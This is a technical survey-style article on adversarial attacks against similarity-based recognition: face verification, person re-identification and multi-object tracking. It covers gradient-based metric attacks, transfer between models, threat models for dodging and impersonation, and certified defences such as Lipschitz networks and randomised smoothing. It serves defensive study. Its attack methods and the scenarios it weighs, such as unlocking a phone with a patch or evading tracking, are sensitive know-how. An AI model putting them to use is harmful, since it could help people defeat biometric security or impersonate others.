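# Adversarial attacks on similarity-based recognition and tracking systems

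## How recognition by similarity works and what an attacker can change

Similarity-based recognition identifies people and objects by comparing images. A neural network turns each image into a vector, usually a list of a few hundred numbers, and the system measures how close that vector is to others. Person re-identification (re-ID) uses these comparisons to find the same person in images from different cameras. Face verification uses them to decide whether two face images show the same person, as in unlocking a phone. Multi-object tracking (MOT) follows several people or vehicles through a video and gives each a constant identity number. Many trackers compare appearance vectors to do this.

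An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the input that makes such a system make a mistake. The change can be pixel noise too faint to see, a printed patch on a pair of glasses, or the path a pedestrian takes across a street. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with discovering adversarial examples in image classifiers, the networks that sort a picture into one of a fixed list of classes. Recognition by similarity uses distances instead of such a list when it decides, so an attack on it has to corrupt a distance.

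### From an image to a vector

The vector is called an embedding. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) describes a network $f$ that maps a face image $x$ to a point $f(x)$ with 128 coordinates, scaled to length 1. All embeddings therefore lie on the surface of a sphere. The squared distance between any two is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, and ranges from 0 to 4. Euclidean distance and cosine similarity therefore rank images in the same order by similarity to a given face. The network and the distance together form a learned similarity metric, since training the network is what makes the distance a measure of identity.

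Training reduces a number called the loss, and three kinds of loss are common. The simplest treats each person in the training set as a class. The network gets an extra final layer with one output per person, and the identity loss, as Ye, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning for Person Re-identification*, write it, is

$$L_{id} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $p(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct person for image $i$. This is easy to train, but nothing in it directly requires two images of one person to lie close together. It only requires them to fall on the right side of the boundaries between classes.

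Triplet loss works on distances from the start. It takes an anchor image $a$, a positive image $p$ of the same person and a negative image $n$ of someone else, and penalises the network unless the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive by a margin $\alpha$:

$$L_{tri} = \max\left(0,\ \|f(a)-f(p)\|^2 - \|f(a)-f(n)\|^2 + \alpha\right).$$

Schroff and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2. Most triplets satisfy the condition early in training and then contribute nothing, so training depends heavily on which triplets are chosen. Always taking the hardest negative could make the network map every image to the same point. They therefore looked for "semi-hard" negatives, which are farther from the anchor than the positive is but still inside the margin.

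Angular-margin loss returns to the class layer and makes its task harder. In *ArcFace* (2018), Deng, Guo and colleagues scale both the embedding and each person's column of weights in the last layer to a fixed length, so that a column acts as a centre for that person on the sphere. The score for person $j$ then depends only on the angle $\theta_j$ between embedding and centre. During training they add a penalty $m$ to the angle for the correct person $y$:

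$$L_{arc} = -\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}}.$$

With $m = 0.5$ radians (about 29 degrees) and a scale $s$ of 64, an image has to lie well inside its own person's region before the loss becomes small. Training therefore produces tighter clusters with wider gaps between them.

The class layer is removed after training because it can only match an image to people in the training data, and a deployed system has to handle people it wasn't trained on. Deng and colleagues kept only the embedding network, which yields 512 numbers per face, and removed from the training data anyone who also appeared in the test data. Re-ID research also uses different people for training and testing. Bai, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification*, describe the usual division of Market-1501, a standard dataset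 of pedestrian images, into 750 people for training and 751 others for testing. Schroff and colleagues objected that anyone using a classifier's inner layer has to hope that its representation works for new faces. The later success of *ArcFace* suggests that it does, at least on ordinary images.

The missing class layer makes attacks designed for classifiers less suited to these systems. Such attacks push an image across a class boundary, but as Bai and colleagues point out, two images can cross a boundary and stay about the same distance apart. Their metric attack optimises the distance between embeddings instead of the training loss. In their opening illustration, faint noise on the stored images cut the similarity of a true match from 0.829 to 0.105 and raised that of a wrong match from 0.120 to 0.803.

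### Three decision rules

A distance is not yet a decision, and the three tasks turn distances into decisions by different rules.

In re-ID, the query image is the probe and the stored images form the gallery. The system computes each gallery image's similarity to the probe and sorts the gallery by that score. Ye and colleagues note that most research assumes the person sought is in the gallery, which they call the closed-world setting. A pure ranking always puts some image first, even when the person is absent. Some systems then re-rank the list using similarities among the gallery images themselves, so an image's final place depends on its neighbours as well as on the probe.

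Face verification compares one pair. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition*, state the rule as

$$C(x^a, x^b) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ D(x^a, x^b) < \delta, \ \text{ otherwise } 0,$$

where $D$ is the distance between the embeddings and $\delta$ a threshold that the operator fixes in advance. Schroff and colleagues give an example in which a threshold of 1.1 on squared distance separates every pair correctly, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.45. No other face enters into the decision.

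A tracker assigns identities to all the objects in a frame together. In the common design, a detector first draws a box around each object. For each existing track, a Kalman filter (a standard method for estimating position and velocity from noisy observations) predicts where the box should now be. In the next step, called association, the tracker computes a cost for pairing each detection with each track and uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the set of pairs with the lowest total cost. Each matched detection takes its track's identity number.

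What goes into the cost varies, and this matters for any claim that a weakness in re-ID carries over to tracking. *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (2016), which introduced the tracker SORT, uses only the position and size of boxes and ignores appearance altogether. Wojke, Bewley and Paulus (2017), in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric*, added an embedding network trained on re-ID data, with more than 1.1 million images of 1,261 pedestrians. Their tracker, DeepSORT, combines a motion cost and an appearance cost:

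$$c_{i,j} = \lambda\, d_{motion}(i,j) + (1-\lambda)\, d_{appearance}(i,j).$$

In their tests they set $\lambda$ to 0, so that appearance alone determined the cost, but the tracker still used motion to reject any pair whose detection lay too far from the predicted position. An attacker who corrupts the embedding therefore still has to be near that position to be matched.

Trackers also differ in how they store appearance. DeepSORT keeps each track's last 100 embeddings and uses the smallest distance to any of them, so one misleading entry can attract false matches until newer entries replace it. *Towards Real-Time Multi-Object Tracking* (2019) instead describes a running average in which the old average keeps a weight of 0.9 at each update. A single bad frame then makes up a tenth of the average, and about 3.5% after ten more matches. The tracker in *FusionSORT* (2025) also uses an average,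 and extracts appearance only from high-confidence detections, for the first of its matching steps.

| Task | What the system compares | Rule | What an attack has to achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-ID | One probe with every gallery image | Sort by similarity | Change the order |
| Face verification | Two face images | Distance below a fixed threshold | Cross the threshold |
| MOT | All detections with all tracks, in every frame | Lowest total cost, by position and sometimes appearance | Make a wrong pairing the cheapest overall |

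The same small shift in an embedding may therefore reorder a crowded gallery but leave a face pair on the same side of the threshold and have no effect on a tracker whose motion check excludes the wrong match.

### How researchers measure performance and damage

Rank-1 accuracy in re-ID is the share of probes for which the top gallery image shows the right person. It ignores the rest of the ranking, although a gallery usually holds several images of the same person. Mean average precision (mAP) takes all of them into account. For each probe, one calculates the precision (the share of images so far that are correct) at every rank where a correct image appears, then averages these values. The mean of these averages over all probes is the mAP. If a probe has two correct images, at ranks 1 and 4, the precisions are 1 and 0.5 and the average is 0.75, although rank-1 accuracy would count the probe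 as a full success. Bai and colleagues' baseline network had a rank-1 accuracy of 91.3% on Market-1501 but an mAP of only 77.5. *Transformer for Object Re-Identification* (2024) still treats both as the standard measures and adds a newer one, mINP, which is based on the rank of the hardest correct match.

Face verification can wrongly match two different people (a false accept) or fail to match two images of the same person (a false reject). For a threshold $d$, Schroff and colleagues define the false accept rate as the share of different-person pairs with a distance of at most $d$. The true accept rate is the same share for same-person pairs, and the false reject rate is 100% minus the true accept rate. Lowering the threshold reduces false accepts but increases false rejects, so either rate means little without the other. Researchers usually report the true accept rate at a fixed false accept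 rate.

For tracking, an identity switch occurs when a person or vehicle under observation gets a different number from the one it had. *MOTChallenge* (2020), the description of a widely used set of benchmarks, distinguishes this local count from IDF1, which covers the whole video. To compute IDF1, the evaluator pairs each true trajectory with the predicted track that best overlaps it in time, then counts detections with the correct identity (IDTP), false ones (IDFP) and missing ones (IDFN):

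$$IDF1 = \frac{2\,IDTP}{2\,IDTP + IDFP + IDFN}.$$

Suppose two people walk through 100 frames and the tracker permanently swaps their ID numbers halfway through. That makes two switches and an IDF1 of 50%. If the tracker instead swaps the numbers back two frames later, there are four switches but an IDF1 of 98%. The first case is far worse for an operator following a suspect, but the switch count alone would rank it as better. *CHIRLA* (2025), a newer dataset for tracking and re-ID, reports both measures because IDF1 puts more emphasis on the quality of identity matching.

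The older summary score, multi-object tracking accuracy (MOTA), combines missed objects, false detections and identity switches. It barely reflects identity attacks. DeepSORT's benchmark results included 781 identity switches, 12,852 false detections and 56,668 misses, so switches made up about 1% of the errors. Adding appearance information had reduced switches by 45%, from 1,423 to 781, but MOTA rose only from 59.8 to 61.4.

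Attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, which studies define differently. Yang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the system decided correctly before it and wrongly after it. Tracking studies have usually counted an attack as successful when the tracker gives the target a new number. Success rates from different tasks are therefore not comparable, and in face verification the rate also depends on the threshold.

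### Goals, knowledge and access

In dodging, which Kilany and Mahfouz call obfuscation, the attacker tries to keep the system from matching two images of the same person. In impersonation, the attacker tries to get a match with a chosen other person. Bai and colleagues call the equivalent attacks in re-ID non-targeted and targeted. There, the attacker succeeds by pushing a true match down the ranking or lifting a false one to the top.

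Tracking gives an attacker two more possible goals. One is an identity switch, in which a person gets a new number and the old track ends. The other, identity transfer, is more specific. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) defines it for an attacker with number A and a bystander with number B. From some moment on, the bystander carries A and the attacker carries a different number. Because A stays in use, an operator may not notice the error.

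Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute exactly how each pixel affects the embedding. A black-box attacker lacks the weights, but may build the attack on a surrogate, a model the attacker does have, hoping that it also works on the target. A black-box attacker can also use only queries, submitting an image, observing the score or the decision, then adjusting the image and trying again. Kilany and Mahfouz also list a "semi-white-box" form, in which the attacker trains an image generator against a known model and afterwards no longer needs that model. White-box attacks seem more realistic than Kilany and Mahfouz suggest. They doubt such attacks because designers rarely disclose their parameters, but both Deng and colleagues and Wojke and colleagues published trained models, and anyone who deploys such a model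 unchanged gives white-box knowledge to every attacker who guesses which one it is.

What an attacker can change depends on their access. Someone with access to the digital file can alter every pixel, normally within a perturbation budget that keeps the change invisible. Someone who can only put an object in front of the camera has to print or wear a pattern that still works when the angle, distance and light change. Someone who can do neither can still choose how to move. Wang and colleagues criticise earlier attacks on trackers for requiring full read and write access to the video feed. In their own attack, the video is genuine and only the attacker's path is unusual.

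### Which combinations are plausible

A person walking past a networked camera cannot access the system's files or see its scores. A realistic attacker wears something or moves in a certain way, and develops the attack on a surrogate or public model. Dodging is the more natural goal, since impersonation also requires images of the other person and a pattern that brings the two embeddings together under each camera. Changing gallery files, as Bai and colleagues did in their tests, requires an insider, a break-in, or a database that accepts outside images.

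A phone is nearly the reverse case, because the attacker wants to impersonate the owner, holds the device and gets an answer to every attempt. But phones usually demand a passcode after a few failures, which limits the number of queries. The owner's photographs are often easy to find, so the attacker can prepare a patch on a surrogate model beforehand. Yang and colleagues point out that a patch can be conspicuous where nobody is watching, and give unlocking phones and cars and paying at vending machines as examples. At a border gate, staff would probably notice the same patch. Digital changes become plausible when a bank or other service verifies faces remotely and the attacker can feed it a prepared image in place of the camera's.

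An attacker near a vehicle is another road user, who can use an object or move but has no access to the car's video and gets feedback only from how the car behaves. Wang and colleagues consider both a robot or autonomous car that can follow a computed path precisely and a human who can only approximate one. They assume that either attacker knows where the camera is and can observe the target, which is more plausible for a fixed camera on a wall than for one on a moving car. In the white-box setting they attack SORT, which compares bounding boxes and not embeddings, so an attack by movement alone exploits the tracker's motion prediction rather than a learned similarity metric.

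## Mathematical analysis of how an input change moves an embedding

An attacker who has the network's weights can treat the attack as an optimisation problem. A distance needs two ends, so the attack needs a reference image, which Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch, in *Vulnerability of Person Re-Identification Models to Metric Adversarial Attacks*, call a guide. Let $x$ be the image under attack, $g$ the guide and $\delta$ the perturbation. For dodging, the guide shows the same person and the attacker solves

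$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(g)\big),$$

where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. For impersonation, the guide shows the chosen other person and the attacker minimises the same distance.

### From a distance to a pixel change

Neither problem has an exact solution for a deep network, so attackers work with a local approximation. For a small change, the distance grows by about $\nabla D \cdot \delta$, where the gradient $\nabla D$ lists how fast $D$ rises with each pixel value. Each pixel adds its own term to this sum. The best use of the budget is therefore to move every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the distance. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

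$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x D).$$

An impersonator subtracts the step instead of adding it.

The approximation gets worse as the change grows, so the iterative version (I-FGSM) takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x_{n+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x_n + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla D(x_n))\big).$$

The clip function returns any pixel that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from its original value to the edge of the budget. Bai and colleagues used $\epsilon = 5$ and $\alpha = 1$, and their rule for the number of steps gives about six. The momentum version (MI-FGSM) follows a running sum of gradients,

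$$m_{n+1} = \mu\, m_n + \frac{\nabla D(x_n)}{\|\nabla D(x_n)\|_1},$$

and steps along $\mathrm{sign}(m_{n+1})$. With $\mu = 1$, their setting, old gradients count as much as new ones. In their tests I-FGSM did the most damage to the network whose gradients it used, and MI-FGSM did the most to other networks. A direction that persists over several steps probably depends less on the quirks of one network.

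The same steps applied to a classification loss can leave distances nearly unchanged. Suppose two images of one person have embeddings 0.8 apart, and one of them lies 0.1 from a class boundary. Pushing that embedding just across the boundary changes its predicted class, but its distance to the other stays between 0.7 and 0.9. An attack can also raise the classification loss by changing only the length of the raw embedding, and this change disappears when the system scales the embedding to length 1. Bai and colleagues found that mAP was 52.9 after a classification attack and 0.4 after the metric attack.

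Pushing an image away from one guide usually separates it from the person's other images too. Bouniot and colleagues show this with the triangle inequality. If $\hat{x}$ is the attacked image and $x_j$ another image of the same person, then

$$D(\hat{x}, x_j) \ge D(\hat{x}, g) - D(x_j, g),$$

with all distances between embeddings. The last term is small because $x_j$ and $g$ show the same person, so a large distance to the guide forces a large distance to $x_j$. This is enough to fail a fixed threshold. It may not be enough to change a ranking, because the embedding can move into an empty region where the person's own images are still its nearest neighbours. Pulling towards someone else avoids the empty region, but a weak pull may leave the image close to its own cluster. Bouniot and colleagues therefore combine the two in one attack.

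### Why an image cannot push itself away without a random start

An attacker may have no second photograph of the person. The clean image could then serve as its own guide, with the attacker maximising

$$h(\delta) = \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|^2.$$

By the chain rule,

$$\nabla h(\delta) = 2\,J(x+\delta)^{\top}\big(f(x+\delta) - f(x)\big),$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each embedding coordinate changes with each pixel value. At $\delta = 0$ the bracket is zero, and so is the gradient, whatever the network. FGSM and I-FGSM then take a step of zero, and MI-FGSM has to divide zero by zero. The clean image is the bottom of a valley: the distance rises around it, but there is no slope at the lowest point to indicate a direction. Changing the distance function does not help. The cosine similarity of an image with itself is already at its maximum of 1, so its gradient is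 zero too, and the unsquared Euclidean distance has no gradient at that point.

Bouniot and colleagues' Self Metric Attack first adds random noise $\eta$ within the budget, because the gradient is zero at the clean image. The embedding difference is then about $J\eta$ and the gradient about $2J^{\top}J\eta$. Multiplying by $J^{\top}J$ amplifies the parts of the noise to which the network is sensitive and suppresses the rest. Over several steps the perturbation turns towards the most sensitive input directions, although the sign and clip operations make this approximate. When the guide is a different photograph, the two embeddings already differ, so the attack can start from the clean image.

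An attacker can dodge recognition with only their own picture and a model, but to impersonate someone, they also need to know where that person's embedding lies.

### How far an embedding has to turn

Consider a face verification system that accepts a pair when the cosine similarity is at least 0.4, which corresponds to an angle of at most 66.4 degrees. Two images of one person have a cosine of 0.7 and so lie 45.6 degrees apart. Two unrelated people have a cosine of 0 and lie 90 degrees apart. If the attacker turns one embedding by an angle $\omega$, the new cosine is

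$$\cos\theta' = \cos\theta\cos\omega + \sin\theta\sin\omega\cos\varphi,$$

where $\theta$ is the old angle and $\varphi$ the angle between the direction of the turn and the direction straight towards the other embedding.

| Goal | Direction of the turn | Smallest turn that reaches the threshold | Same movement as a straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging, from cosine 0.7 | Straight away ($\varphi = 180°$) | 20.8° | 0.36 |
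| Dodging, from cosine 0.7 | At right angles ($\varphi = 90°$) | 55.2° | 0.93 |
| Impersonation, from cosine 0 | Straight towards ($\varphi = 0°$) | 23.6° | 0.41 |

The smallest turns that achieve dodging and impersonation are almost equal. Dodging can need the larger turn, as when a genuine pair starts at a cosine of 0.9 and needs a turn of 40.6 degrees. The two attacks differ more in how precisely the attacker has to aim. With a turn of 30 degrees, dodging works in any direction within 54.7 degrees of directly away from the original match, while impersonation works only within 36.9 degrees of directly towards the target. A turn at right angles to these direct routes eventually breaks the genuine match but never brings the unrelated pair closer.

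The gap widens in high dimensions, where a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to any given one. With 512 coordinates, $\cos\varphi$ for a random direction typically lies within about 0.04 of zero. A random turn of 60 degrees would then dodge in about 97% of cases. Impersonation would require a $\cos\varphi$ of at least 0.4 even at the best turning angle, which is about nine standard deviations from the mean, so it would practically never happen. Real networks do not turn embeddings in uniformly random directions, so these figures only illustrate the geometry. They suggest that a crude attack can dodge by moving the embedding a long way, but that impersonation requires aiming the move well.

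The angles alone do not determine how much the pixels must change. A network may be more sensitive to pixel changes that turn an embedding towards a particular other person than to those that turn it directly away from another image of the same person, so a larger turn can require a smaller pixel change.

### Bounding the movement

A Lipschitz bound connects the two spaces. A network is $L$-Lipschitz if, for every image and every change,

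$$\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

Here $\|\delta\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of the whole pixel change, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. The genuine pair in the example is safe from any change shorter than $0.36/L$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a perturbation budget that lets each value change by 5 on the scale of 0 to 255 allows a change of length 7.6. To guarantee that the pair is safe within that budget, $L$ would have to be at most about 0.048.

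Such a network could still tell people apart in principle. It would have to place two strangers' embeddings about 1.41 apart, which requires their images to be at least 30 apart in pixel space. Two images whose pixel values typically differ by a quarter of the brightness range are about 97 apart. However, ordinary training does nothing to keep $L$ small.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that every feed-forward network of standard layers has a finite Lipschitz constant, except those with attention layers, the main component of transformers. The statement in *RetrievalGuard* (Wu, Zhang and Huang, 2022) that deep networks are commonly known not to be Lipschitz continuous is therefore too strong. However, an operator does not know the constant's value. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid upper bound, but usually a very pessimistic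 one. Fifty layers with a constant of 1.2 each already give a product of about 9,100, which shrinks the guaranteed radius for the genuine pair to 0.00004. Scaling the embedding to length 1 can also magnify a small change without limit, because it divides by the length of the raw vector, which may be very small.

One remedy is to build the network from layers whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1, so that the whole network's constant is too. Brau and colleagues describe three ways of doing this: a penalty during training, which enforces the constraint only approximately; a formula that converts any weights into admissible ones; and an optimiser that keeps the weights admissible throughout training. Computing the resulting guarantee takes a single pass through the network. A small constant doesn't help if the embeddings of different people also crowd together, so training must also widen the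 margins. *LipSim* (2023) applies the idea to image similarity. It trains a 1-Lipschitz network to imitate the embeddings of DreamSim, an existing model of how alike two images look, and then trains it further with a loss that rewards wide margins. Its certificates concern which of two images looks more like a reference, which resembles ranking a gallery of two by appearance rather than identity. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certificates with radii comparable to those for convolutional networks.

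### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing obtains a known constant without redesigning the network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) developed it for classifiers, which take a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. An embedding is a vector and cannot be put to a vote, so Wu and colleagues average instead:

$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[f(x+z)], \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

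The noisy copies of two similar images overlap heavily, so their average embeddings cannot be far apart. For embeddings of length 1, Wu and colleagues obtain a Lipschitz constant of $\sqrt{2/(\pi\sigma^2)}$, or about $0.8/\sigma$. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2022) proves the same constant. The constant does not depend on the number of coordinates or on the network.

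To turn this into a certificate for retrieval, Wu and colleagues define the margin $d$ as the distance from the query to the nearest wrong gallery image minus the distance to the nearest right one. A movement shorter than $d/2$ cannot change whether the top image is right, because it raises the second distance by less than $d/2$ and lowers the first by less than $d/2$. With a slightly tighter form of the bound, the certified radius is

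$$r = 2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{d}{8}\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A margin of 0.5 and $\sigma = 0.5$ give a radius of 0.16. The formula also has a ceiling. Since $d$ cannot exceed 2, $r$ cannot exceed $1.35\sigma$, however good the network. At $\sigma = 1$, where the noise is as large as the whole brightness range, that is still less than one grey level per pixel for a change spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

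The certificate holds only if the gallery stays unchanged, so it does not cover attacks like Bai and colleagues' changes to gallery files. The system must also use the smoothed embedding in operation, since the original network gains no protection. The average is estimated from samples, so the guarantee holds with a chosen probability, which was 99% in Wu and colleagues' tests. They used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took about three minutes on one graphics processor. That is too slow for a tracker following ten people at 25 frames per second, which needs 250 embeddings every second. The certificate guarantees only that a result is stable, so if the system already confuses two people, it can certify that error.

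A patch falls far outside these radii. For example, a patch that covers 5% of the same image and changes its pixels by about 0.3 has a length of roughly 26.

### Published radii

Wu and colleagues tested product, bird and car images, although they name re-ID as an application. For each radius, they plot the share of queries whose top result is correct and certified. More noise extends the curve to larger radii but lowers its starting point, because the network is less accurate on noisy images. Training on noisy images improved the results at every noise level.

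Pautov and colleagues certify a classifier that assigns an image to the nearest class average, a rule similar to comparing a detection with a track's average embedding. The certified radius is the distance from the smoothed embedding to the boundary between the two nearest averages, $c_1$ and $c_2$, divided by the Lipschitz constant. The published formula for that distance appears to be wrong, because it divides by $2\|c_2 - c_1\|^2$ instead of $2\|c_2 - c_1\|$. This overstates the distance when the averages are less than 1 apart, so the paper's certified accuracies need checking before anyone relies on them.

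In *Feature-Space Smoothing*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) certify a radius within which the smoothed embedding of an attacked image keeps a cosine of at least 0.5 with the clean embedding. They tested three general-purpose image encoders, including CLIP, on 2,500 photographs. The average certified radius was between 0.009 and 0.134 for the encoders alone. It rose to between 0.248 and 0.514 when they added a denoiser before the encoder and a small correcting network after it. Spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of 0.514 is only about a third of a grey level per pixel.

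A guaranteed cosine of 0.5 with the clean embedding would not protect the genuine pair in the angle example, because it permits a turn of 60 degrees and 20.8 degrees is enough to break the match. The guaranteed cosine would have to be 0.935. With that value in Xia and colleagues' formula, the best average radius at $\sigma = 0.25$ falls from 0.304 to about 0.01, and at $\sigma = 0.5$ the average image receives no certificate for any of their encoders. Face networks may tolerate noise better or worse than these encoders, but the calculation indicates how hard it is to certify a match at a verification threshold.

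Certificates understate actual resistance. For the protected CLIP encoder with $\sigma = 0.5$, Xia and colleagues certified 0.8% of images against input changes of length 0.75. When they attacked the encoder with full knowledge of the defence, 98% of images still kept a cosine above 0.5 at a length of 2, but only 5.4% did at a length of 8, which is close to the 7.6 that a five-level budget allows.

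Smoothing the decision may suit face verification better than smoothing the embedding. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) smooths the decision for perceptual hashes, short codes used to recognise altered copies of known images. The reference stays fixed, as an enrolled face would, and the attacker may change only the query. The system compares many noisy copies of the query with the reference and takes the majority answer. If $p$ is a lower confidence bound on the share of copies that match, the certified radius is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With $p = 0.99$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, the radius is 0.58. The same formula certifies a rejection when most copies fail to match, so it covers impersonation as well as dodging.

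Certificates for face recognition appear to be rare. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) applies smoothing to semantic changes, which alter a face but should preserve its identity, so its radii do not measure pixel change. Certified accuracy was "remarkably low" although the models had resisted the attacks tried on them, and the paper concludes that stronger attacks could fool them. This conclusion does not follow, because a missing certificate may only mean that the bound is loose.

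### What the mathematics predicts about transfer

Suppose an attacker builds a perturbation on network 1 and uses it against network 2. To first order, a one-step attack changes the second network's distance by

$$\Delta D_2 \approx \epsilon \sum_i \frac{\partial D_2}{\partial x_i}\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial D_1}{\partial x_i}\right).$$

If the two gradients agree in sign on only half the pixels, the terms largely cancel and the attack has little effect. If all pixels matter equally, agreement on 55% of them yields a tenth of the white-box effect, and agreement on 75% yields half. The sum depends on how the two networks respond to pixels, and those responses can differ even when the networks use the same distance function. For example, one network could measure only clothing colour and another only face shape. Even if both compared embeddings by cosine, an attack on the first would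 not move the second's embedding.

An attack can also transfer between networks whose embeddings look different. Rotating all of a network's embeddings by the same amount changes their coordinates but not the distances between them, so an attack on the original network works equally well on the rotated version. For small input changes, the networks need to match in $J^{\top}J$, the matrix that determines which input directions move the embedding and how far. Bai and colleagues' results are consistent with this. I-FGSM images that reduced their first network's mAP to almost zero left three other re-ID networks with about a third of theirs, although all four used the same Euclidean distance. Averaging the distances of several surrogates should improve transfer, because it favours input directions that move the embeddings of all of them.

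Transfer should therefore be easiest between a re-ID model and a tracker such as DeepSORT, whose embedding network was trained on re-ID data and also takes images of whole people as input. It should be harder between re-ID and face verification, because the face network receives an enlarged crop of a region that fills few pixels in the re-ID network's input. A tracker that ignores appearance has no embedding for such an attack to move. Dodging should also transfer more readily than impersonation, because turning an embedding far in an unplanned direction can still break a match but will rarely bring it near a chosen person's embedding. These predictions rest on a first-order approximation, which may not hold for the largest perturbations.

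## Laboratory attacks on person re-identification

Laboratory tests of re-ID attacks share a basic design. Researchers train a network on a public dataset, rank the gallery for each probe, change some of the images, and rank the gallery again. The drop in mAP measures the attack's effect. Studies differ in which images they change, what the attacker knows, and how much the target model differs from the one used to build the attack.

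### Changing the gallery

Bai and colleagues trained four convolutional networks on Market-1501: a ResNet-50, a ResNeXt-50 and a DenseNet-121 with identity loss, and a second ResNet-50 with triplet loss. The attack pushed gallery images away from the probe of the same person, with a perturbation budget of 5. The iterative version reduced the mAP of the ResNet-50 trained with identity loss from 77.52 to 0.367 and increased the average distance between a probe and its true matches from 0.80 to 1.42. A single-step version with the same budget reduced the mAP to 7.05, and the classification attack reduced it to 52.93.

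An mAP of 0.367 is close to chance. The gallery holds 19,732 images of 751 people, an average of at most about 26 per person, so a random order would give an mAP between 0.1 and 0.2. On DukeMTMC-reID, another standard dataset, the same attack reduced mAP from 67.72 to 0.178.

The attack was much less effective on networks it was not built for. The table gives the mAP on Market-1501 after the momentum attack, which transferred best. HACNN and Mancs are re-ID networks with attention modules, which give more weight to some parts of an image than to others.

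| Attack built on | ResNet-50 | ResNeXt-50 | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 (triplet) | HACNN | Mancs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 77.5 | 78.2 | 79.1 | 67.9 | 75.3 | 82.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8 | 22.2 | 25.5 | 21.4 | 38.0 | 30.9 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 23.0 | 1.0 | 30.8 | 28.5 | 41.8 | 39.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 22.3 | 26.1 | 1.0 | 26.3 | 38.9 | 35.3 |
| ResNet-50 (triplet) | 32.3 | 39.6 | 41.5 | 0.4 | 47.6 | 43.2 |

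Among attacks built on a single surrogate, the one using DenseNet-121 damaged the first ResNet-50 most, reducing its mAP to 22.29. The attack using the triplet-trained ResNet-50 reduced it only to 32.31, although the two networks share an architecture. In the other direction, an attack built on the first ResNet-50 damaged the triplet-trained network about as much as it damaged the others. A shared architecture is therefore a poor guide to how well an attack transfers, and an attack that transfers from one network to another won't necessarily transfer in reverse.

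Using several surrogates together worked better, as the first-order analysis predicts. When Bai and colleagues attacked the average of the other three networks' distances, the first ResNet-50's mAP fell to 14.94 with momentum and 14.55 without. The attack was weaker on the surrogates themselves, whose combined mAP was 5.9 with momentum and 3.8 without.

This experiment gives the attacker a great deal of access, including the ability to rewrite stored images and knowledge of which photograph the operator will search with. Anyone with write access to the gallery could simply delete the images or change the names attached to them, but adding noise leaves the records looking intact to someone who checks them. The attacker has to change every image of the person, because a single clean one could still rank first. The changes also have to come before the system computes the embeddings, since later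 edits have no effect if the system stores embeddings and never recomputes them.

A compromised camera that alters images before they reach the database would meet the second condition, but the attacker could hardly know the probe image in advance. It therefore matters whether the attack requires that knowledge.

### Attacks with and without reference images

Bouniot and colleagues provide a test of this, although they changed the probe and left the gallery intact. Their Self Metric Attack needs only the image under attack and a random start. Their Furthest-Negative Attack needs a collection of images of several people, including the person in the probe. It works as follows:

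1. Average the embeddings of each person's available images.
2. Find the person whose average lies furthest from the image under attack.
3. At each step, move the image away from its own person's other images and towards those of the furthest person.

In their tests, it used about four images of each of the two people. They compared both attacks with Bai and colleagues' method, which pushes the embedding away from that of one image of the same person, and with an older opposite-direction attack, which pulls the embedding towards the same vector with every sign reversed. All four attacks had full access to the network and a budget of 5. The table gives the mAP on Market-1501 for two ResNet-50 networks, with images ranked by Euclidean distance and by cosine similarity.

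| Attack | Other images needed | Identity loss, Euclidean | Identity loss, cosine | Triplet loss, Euclidean | Triplet loss, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | | 76.02 | 77.53 | 67.72 | 67.22 |
| Opposite-direction | None | 43.73 | 75.65 | 25.65 | 63.02 |
| Single guide | One of the same person | 3.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Self-metric | None | 2.34 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Furthest-negative | Several, of two or more people | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

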